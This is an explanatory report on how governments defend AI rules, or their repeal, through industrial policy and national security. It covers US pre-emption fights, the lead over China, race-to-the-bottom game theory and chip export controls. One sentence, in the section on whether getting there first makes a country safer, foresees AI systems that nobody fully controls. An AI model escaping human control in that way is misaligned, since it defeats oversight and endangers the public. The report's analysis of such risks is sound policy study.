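# How governments justify AI rules by industrial policy and national security

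## Why governments tie AI rules to growth and national security

AI regulation means the binding rules that governments place on building, selling and using artificial intelligence. The usual defence of these rules is that they prevent harm, such as unfair hiring decisions or unsafe medical devices. Governments now also defend the rules, or their repeal, as a way to help national industry and gain power over rival states.

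In January 2025 two governments took opposite steps on AI rules within two days of each other and gave overlapping reasons. South Korea enacted its main AI law on 21 January. The law singles out "high-impact" systems, such as those that help run water supplies or assess loan applicants, and requires foreign AI companies to name a representative in the country. Article 1 of the law, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists human rights, dignity and quality of life among its purposes, together with "strengthening national competitiveness". On 23 January President Donald Trump, who had already revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI safety, signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The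 new order directed officials to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under the old one that stood in the way of US "global AI dominance". Its stated aims were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

These two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A country whose firms already lead may lose more from delay than a country whose firms mainly need customers. But each position depends on claims about how rules affect markets and states that could be wrong.

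### Terms

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has and how strong they are. Subsidies and tariffs are the familiar tools, but a safety rule also counts if its purpose is to move business towards domestic firms. An export control requires a government licence to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons.

Much of the argument concerns a small group of AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can stop being one without changing. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to everyone. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, comes largely from specialised chips in data centres. Governments can count these chips and stop them at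 a border, which they can't do with ideas.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Governments disagree about how much control is enough.

### The speed argument

The case for lighter rules has three premises, which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri sets out in order to attack them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives them roughly as follows:

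1. A burst of speed now produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly close.
2. Rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than fast, lightly governed development takes away.

The conclusion is that a government should cut or postpone regulation until its firms are safely ahead. The argument fails if any premise is false.

Abiri's best evidence is that the top US model's lead over the top Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This is one measure over thirteen months, and votes on chat answers may miss differences in harder work. Abiri concedes that even a one-year lead could justify the gamble if it brought something decisive, such as a breakthrough in defence.

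The evidence on delay is more indirect. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and Abiri cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato which found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. If the effects of AI rules are similarly small, dropping the rules would do little to speed up development. But the effects may be larger, because waiting several months for approval does more harm in an industry where models go out of date within a year.

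### Strategic trade theory

Supporters of the speed argument assume that a country gains when its own firms, rather than foreign ones, hold a market. Classical trade theory gives little support for this assumption, because firms in a fully competitive market earn only enough to stay in business. Infant-industry protection is an old exception. A young industry often has higher costs than its established foreign competitors, and temporary government protection may give it time to learn to compete unaided. If it never does, domestic buyers keep paying for worse or more expensive products.

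In the 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer gave another reason, which *Policy rivalry among industrial states* relates to the infant-industry tradition. Some industries have such large economies of scale that the world has room for only one profitable firm. That firm earns unusually high profits, and its home country benefits. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) illustrates the idea with two aircraft makers, Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe. Each firm decides whether to build a new plane, which it would sell only outside America and Europe.

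| What the firms do | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit without a subsidy | Airbus's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Only Boeing builds | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Airbus builds | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boeing has a head start and can commit before Airbus decides. Without a subsidy, Airbus would lose 5 by building alongside Boeing, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100. Now suppose that before Boeing commits, Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it builds. Airbus would then earn 5 even with Boeing in the market, so it will build whatever Boeing does. Boeing would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out. Airbus ends up with 110, of which 10 is European taxpayers' money and 100 is profit that would have gone to America.

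A rule can have the same effect as the subsidy. Krugman points out that protecting a large home market raises the home firm's profit and lowers the foreign firm's if both produce. To extend the example, suppose Europe buys some of the planes itself and adopts a standard that only Airbus can meet. Suppose also that, if both firms build, this shifts 10 of profit from Boeing to Airbus, so that Airbus makes 5 and Boeing loses 15. Boeing stays out again, this time at no cost to the treasury, although European airlines lose a supplier. A licensing test or data-storage rule that foreign AI firms can't satisfy could have the same effect, whatever its drafters intended.

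Krugman did not conclude that governments should do this often. They don't know the numbers in the table, and even the choice between a subsidy and a tax can depend on how firms compete. In work by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman that Krugman cites, an export subsidy is best when the two firms compete over quantity, and an export tax is best when they compete over price. Helping one sector also draws workers and capital out of others, rival governments retaliate, and industries lobby for protection whether or not they fit the theory. For AI, the most awkward limit may be that new firms can enter the market. If there is room for four or five firms, competition removes the extra profit and the subsidy mostly reaches foreign customers as lower prices. Abiri's figures show that the leading developers have had close followers, which is at least a warning sign that this could happen in AI.

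Another reason to favour particular industries is that research often benefits firms that did not pay for it, so the market produces too little of it. Krugman cautions that the benefit is national only if the knowledge stays in the country, as it may when people share it face to face in a place like Silicon Valley. By contrast, anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model and get much of the benefit of its developer's investment.

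### The trust argument

According to the trust argument, hospitals, banks and households hold back from AI because they can't tell which systems are safe. Credible rules or independent tests would help them tell, so more of them would use AI and the economy would grow. Legislators who accept this reasoning can put trust and competitiveness in the same article of a law, as South Korea's did.

The argument fails if people are holding back from AI for other reasons, such as price, lack of skills or doubt that it would be useful to them. It also fails if compliance costs more than the added sales are worth. Abiri makes a similar claim about developers and investors, arguing that they prefer clear rules to uncertain liability. Both claims are testable in principle. If they hold, adoption or investment should rise faster after a rule takes effect than in similar countries without the rule. A survey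 in which people say they want AI regulated is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that they would use AI more if it were regulated.

### The rule-export argument

A country may also hope that others will adopt its rules. Its own firms have already paid to comply, so they would face no handicap abroad, and its government would gain influence over how the technology develops. Whether foreigners do adopt the rules is the weak point. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has studied when this happens. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how the European Union spreads its standards without needing treaties. An interview with Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

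- The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that global companies can't afford to leave it.
- It has institutions capable of writing and enforcing rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
- Companies would sooner follow one standard everywhere than run different versions in different places.

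Bradford puts most weight on the preference for a single standard, which she calls non-divisibility. Its causes can be legal, technical or economic. A legal example is a global merger, which can't go ahead in only some countries. Where the conditions hold, firms voluntarily apply EU rules worldwide. Foreign governments may then copy the rules into law, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for it.

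Companies may be able to vary their AI services by region fairly easily. A company that can switch off a feature for users in one region, or release a model there later, doesn't need to change anything elsewhere. Rules about how developers train a model are harder to confine to one region, since a developer may train one model for all its customers. So the reach of a law such as the EU AI Act depends partly on which stage each rule covers, such as training or release.

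The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, adds a political risk. Its paper *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* says any decline would probably be the fault of EU lawmakers who grow over-confident in their influence and neglect the quality of their laws. Other critics object to the mechanism itself. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, describes market-access conditions as coercion that spreads rules without the democratic participation of the people affected. Bradford says the EU doesn't need to coerce anyone because market forces are enough. The two accounts describe much the same process but differ on whether a company or country that depends on the European market has a free choice.

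### The denial argument and chokepoints

Supporters of export controls argue that withholding certain chips, models or know-how from a rival state makes their own country safer. They reason that the rival needs these things and can't make them or get them elsewhere, and that its loss of capability outweighs the sales domestic firms give up.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain that states gain the power to withhold access by controlling hubs in global economic networks. These networks tend to become concentrated because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, until most traffic passes through a few hubs. Companies build the hubs for efficiency, and states later find other uses for them. A state can watch what passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs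 jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act.

"Weaponized Interdependence" has two main cases, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT is a cooperative based near Brussels whose messaging system banks use to arrange payments. By 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could both collect information from SWIFT and exclude other countries from it. The United States could also get information from the internet's hub companies, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other states off. Advanced AI chips may resemble SWIFT because few firms can make them, but open-weight models do not, because people who already have a copy can use it without going through anyone else.

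Denial fails when the target finds a substitute, and being cut off gives it a strong reason to look for one. Farrell and Newman recall that Germany responded to British control of submarine telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. According to Abiri, Chinese firms responded to US chip controls by stockpiling chips, using cloud services to get around the controls, and speeding up domestic innovation. A control may still be worthwhile if it causes, say, a two-year delay at a time when two years matter, even if the rival ends up more self-sufficient.

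### The independence argument

Countries that rely on foreign AI conclude that they must own or control part of the supply, because a foreign government could cut them off and domestic capacity would let them keep using AI. Clancy and Naugle compare them to a country that buys fighter aircraft it can't design or build, and so will always rely on a foreign partner. Clancy and Naugle also propose measuring AI sovereignty with two fractions: the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from its own sources, and the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own. So far these measures are only concepts, with no calculated scores.

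The argument fails where the domestic product still depends on imported inputs. A national model trained on foreign chips, for example, replaces one dependency with another. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a shortage of any one input stalls growth, so a country with plenty of chips can still lack the electricity or water to use them. Clancy and Naugle also call the costs of AI sovereignty enormous. A government has to weigh those costs against the probability of a supply cut-off, and against cheaper safeguards such as using several suppliers or keeping an open-weight model in reserve.

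### The leverage argument

A country that can't own every part of the AI industry may try to become hard to replace. It gains a say in how AI develops if it supplies something others need, few can supply it as well, and it can attach conditions. British ministers hope the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests AI models, will give Britain this kind of influence.

The idea resembles weaponised interdependence, which *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Expertise alone doesn't meet that definition. A testing body has leverage over AI companies if they can't sell a model without its approval. If it needs a company's consent to examine a model, the company has most of the leverage and the testers have to rely on persuasion. Good methods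 may still spread because other people find them useful, but that is a softer kind of influence, and the country that invented the methods can't easily withdraw them. A state that uses its leverage also gives others a reason to find another supplier.

### Securitisation

Appeals to national security can change how governments make decisions as well as what they decide. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave this idea its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. *Key Concept* (2025), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking, summarises their theory, in which securitisation begins when someone with authority declares that a valued thing, such as the state or a key industry, faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that ordinary political rules would not permit. Until the audience accepts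 it, the declaration is only a "securitising move".

Most official talk about AI and security falls short of this. Trump's order mentions national security alongside economic aims, and presidents routinely undo their predecessors' policies. A much clearer case would be a government that called AI a threat to national survival, won acceptance for that claim and then bypassed its legislature or courts. Abiri describes a subtler effect, in which lenient regulation starts to look like the only patriotic choice once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security. This pressure can shut down a debate even though it operates within ordinary politics.

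Securitisation theory doesn't settle whether a threat is real. Some critics argue that climate change is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment, and someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe could make the same argument about it.

### Why motives are hard to read

A single AI rule can serve several purposes. South Korea requires foreign AI companies to name a local representative, which gives its regulators someone to contact when a system causes harm. The requirement also imposes a cost on foreign companies that Korean ones don't have. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* tells American firms that the law creates both opportunities and new compliance requirements. Legislators could have voted for the law without agreeing on whether they wanted better oversight or an advantage for Korean companies.

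Stated reasons are weak evidence of motives because people choose them to persuade, though a self-serving reason may still be correct. Abiri quotes submissions to the US government in which OpenAI and Google objected to state-level AI laws partly on grounds of national security. The record is thinner in China, where outsiders can't follow internal deliberations and have to infer intentions from public statements and successive versions of a rule. People can also use theories to persuade. Krugman complained that those who see trade as a struggle between nations cite strategic trade theory "as a drunk uses a lamppost", for support and not for illumination.

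What governments do is more informative. Safety, protection of home firms and rivalry with another state should each leave a different pattern:

| Evidence | If the motive is safety | If the motive is protection | If the motive is rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule covers | Every product with the same danger | Mainly products that compete with home firms | Products and buyers linked to the rival |
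| Who gets exemptions | Anyone who can show low risk | Home firms | Allies |
| When the rule changes | After new findings about the danger | After home firms catch up or lobby | After the rival advances or offers a deal |
| What the government will sacrifice | Home firms' sales, if their products are unsafe | Choice and low prices for home buyers | Home firms' sales to the rival |

Early drafts, impact assessments and lobbying records also help, where a government publishes them. Many measures will fit two columns, particularly when a rival state's companies are also the main commercial competitors.

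Bradford applied this kind of test to the charge that EU competition cases against technology companies are disguised protectionism. In most cases, the winners were other American companies, including some that had filed the complaints. This is evidence against protectionism as the main motive, but it doesn't rule that motive out, because a government may try to help its own firms and fail.

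## The American argument that fewer rules keep the lead over China

American officials and companies argue that the United States needs fewer AI rules to stay ahead of one rival, China. In early 2025 they used this argument against federal AI policies. Since then they have used it mostly against state laws, with less success each year.

### How the argument entered US policy

The January 2025 executive order describes existing policies as barriers to US leadership, but it doesn't mention China or give an example of a rule that had slowed a developer. It gave officials 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and 180 days to write an action plan.

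Vice President JD Vance made this case at an AI summit in Paris in February. He said "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025). In a passage quoted by Abiri, Vance also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

In March AI companies sent the White House their advice on the action plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, along with relief from state rules. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted fewer procedural barriers too, but it also cited competition with China as a reason for federal agencies to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly.

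The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. Much of the plan dealt with other policies, including faster permits for data centres, stricter enforcement of chip export controls and federal evaluation of frontier models for security risks. If the American lead grows, it will be hard to tell which of these policies was responsible.

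### The campaign against state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

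Trump then tried to bypass Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC also disputed the commission's power to override state laws.

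Some states have weakened or dropped AI rules without losing in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law, based on notices to consumers, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to reintroduce the bill.

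Other states have passed AI safety laws. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

In 2026 supporters of pre-emption in Congress began to offer federal AI rules in exchange for limits on state ones. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June, would let states go on regulating how people use AI but bar them for three years from regulating how developers build it. In return, the largest developers would face independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle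 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the draft, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but harmful on balance, because it overrode too much state law.

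Later proposals would have overridden less state law. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have barred only new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

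In November Trahan announced a revision that turns the FRONTIER Act into a minimum standard, which would override state laws only where they protect people less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Two more proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none of them would override stronger state laws.

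This change is partly due to the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. But Bullock traces a shift inside the administration to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to take them seriously, and a June executive order sought early government access to the top models. Trump still prefers voluntary measures. The accord he signed in September with the heads of the main AI companies relies largely on them, and he continues to resist anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

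The case for pre-emption mixes two complaints, that state rules are too strict and that there are too many versions of them. A single strict federal law would answer the second complaint as well as a lenient one would. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, came close to saying so at a December debate, where he said the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes pre-emption would bring. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns growth at home and has little bearing on the race with China.

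### Has the lead lasted?

Abiri first tests the speed argument by asking whether the lead lasts, using Chatbot Arena figures that end in February 2025. Better measurements are now available, but their results are mixed.

One way to measure the American lead is to compare when American and Chinese models reached similar levels of capability. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models). Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Inc. Russia reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the most advanced American models.

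Benchmark scores give a less stable picture. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top models, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), that figure came from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Weeks later, Artificial Analysis, which also combines many benchmarks, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse.

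Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. When the best models already score above 80 out of 100, a stronger model has little room to pull ahead, so a 3% gap can hide a large difference on harder work. A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on which models the researcher compares. Scores jump from one release to the next, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as a given Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues that choosing the nearest American model above or below it will over- or underestimate the delay, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines and compare those.

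The gap can look quite different depending on how index points are converted into months. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 index points. But it also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier may have moved faster in 2026, which would explain the difference.

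The evidence that measures the lead in months is more useful for this question, and it only partly supports Abiri's argument. Any single model's advantage disappears within months. But American companies have kept releasing better models, so the American lead has lasted three years without growing into one that China can't close.

Abiri lists three reasons why supporters of the speed argument might expect the lead to last: rivals will struggle to match the leaders' spending on data centres, export controls will hold back their hardware, and customers will find it costly to leave products they already use. A report from the Center for a New American Security adds that early advantages in AI compound. This may be the strongest argument for speed, because even a seven-month lead would matter a great deal if better models sped up the research that produces the next ones.

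None of this shows that deregulation produces the lead. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap may widen to nine months because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and because American companies have made distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. Both measures hold China back regardless of how lightly the United States regulates its own companies.

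### Do rules slow developers enough to matter?

A seven-month lead gives a rough scale for Abiri's second test. A rule that delays each model by a week hardly affects the lead, while a six-month delay could use up most of it.

Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates AI too, so American companies don't face an unregulated rival. That is a fair answer to officials who assume otherwise, but the case is also evidence that approval before release can be slow enough to matter. Once regulators had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, so the delay may depend heavily on how well the regulator works.

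The state laws at the centre of the American fight require much less. A company can write a safety framework while its model is training, and it reports incidents after they happen. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and American companies still have the strongest models. This makes it less likely that the law has held them back much, though nobody knows what they would have released without it.

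Supporters reply that the burden adds up. Schruers warned of conflicting state definitions and of smaller companies leaving states where compliance is too difficult. This worry is reasonable for broad consumer laws but applies less to frontier safety laws, since bills such as Utah's put their heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The speed argument is stronger against the MONITOR Act, which would make developers wait for approval, than against most of the state laws the White House has opposed.

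### Does getting there first make a country safer?

Abiri's third test is the net effect on security. Abiri thinks racing ahead makes a country less safe, and expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody fully controls. Removing rules also removes defences, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Because the technology spreads, a country that races ahead may soon face its own inventions in an adversary's hands.

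The strongest reply is that slowing down alone doesn't remove these dangers. If China builds the same systems a few months later, Americans face the same risks with less power to respond. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within a few years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". On this view, a country must lead in AI to defend itself, and perhaps to set terms for everyone else.

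Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team builds powerful AI first. The probability that this team's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level.

A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If the rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers the rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

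Suppose the United States leads China by 0.2 in capability, enmity is 0.5, and both sides know this. If the United States chooses a safety level of 0.5, China can win by going just below 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.3. Staying behind would give China only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it cuts safety and overtakes. To stay ahead, the United States has to lower its safety level to 0.4. China would then have to drop below 0.2 to win, and staying behind would give it exactly 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it no longer gains by overtaking. The United States wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

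In general, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| US lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

More competitors also raise the risk. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. Information can also be dangerous: when two teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 67%, because closely matched teams know that they are close and cut safety to almost nothing. The danger falls when differences in skill are large compared with what a team gains by taking risks.

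The model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one to the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. An American law requiring a safety level of 0.4 or less changes nothing, because the leader would choose 0.4 anyway. A law requiring 0.6 backfires, because China can then win with a safety level just under 0.4. It prefers that to staying behind, which is worth only 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5). The chance of disaster is still about 60%, and China wins instead of the United States. This is the strongest case for the speed argument. But if the same minimum of 0.6 binds both countries, China can't undercut it, the United States can go up to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

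These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, so a team that finishes a day later gets nothing. If rivals catch up within months and still benefit, as Abiri expects, there is much less reason to cut safety. The model also assumes that effort spent on safety reduces speed by the same amount. If good safety work takes little time, or makes products easier to sell, both teams will do more of it. Each team in the model knows the risk it is taking, whereas a real company may be overconfident. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot watch each other and negotiate.

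The model does support a more careful version of the speed argument, in which a country builds a lead so that it can use that lead to slow down for safety. Amodei took this position in 2026. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the size of US companies' lead over authoritarian regimes limits how far democracies can slow down, and Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

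Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Benchmarks have shown China months behind all year, but people who fear losing the race point to Chinese advantages such as engineers and electricity. Qian finds these overstated. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into equivalent computing power.

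In the model, a lead allows full safety once it equals the enmity, but nobody can measure either on the model's scale. If officials never say what lead would be enough, they can use the speed argument against any rule, however far ahead the country is. The SAFE AI Act would force them to be more specific, because it would let a federal agency require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The agency would have to decide how much of a seven-month lead the country could safely give up.

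## US export controls on AI chips

The United States has been trying to lighten AI rules for its own companies while restricting what Chinese companies can buy. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, has limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The government originally argued for denying China this technology. Since 2025, it has also argued for selling China some chips so that Chinese companies keep relying on American technology.

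### What the rules measure

BIS gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. That is roughly the score of the H100, made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips.

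The 2022 rules also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so designers could escape them by slowing the connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped that test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that the density measure stops companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If a designer split it into three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, all three would fall below the main threshold but would still have a density of 6 and need a licence.

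Export Compliance Daily lists the 2023 thresholds:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Neither measure counts the speed of a chip's memory, which matters a great deal for running a model after training. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the 2023 limits. The H100 does AI calculations 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, but the H20 still sold very well in China. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued that the H20 beat anything Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei could produce, particularly in memory.

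### Buyers, foreign goods and chipmaking tools

Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, Macau and 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses, a policy called a "presumption of denial". Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell to companies headquartered in these countries, even if the buyer is a Beijing company's office in Singapore.

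The rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for selling Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*.

A second set of controls covers tools for making "advanced-node" chips. Holland & Knight (2024) define these as processors made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, storage chips with at least 128 layers, and the densest working memory. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more tools and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS wanted to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

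### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justified denying China advanced chips on the grounds that AI models trained on them could improve weapons and surveillance, and that China wanted such models to help it overtake the American military. It also defended introducing the 2022 controls quickly, arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile tools and parts.

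In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to almost the whole world with its "AI diffusion" rule. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy as many chips as they liked, while China and 22 other countries under arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP, enough for nearly 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments.

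In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The replacement took eighteen months, three times the notice period that BIS had considered too risky in 2023. During that time, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent out the chips' computing power to Chinese developers.

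### The case for selling to China

The administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put the agreement into effect, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

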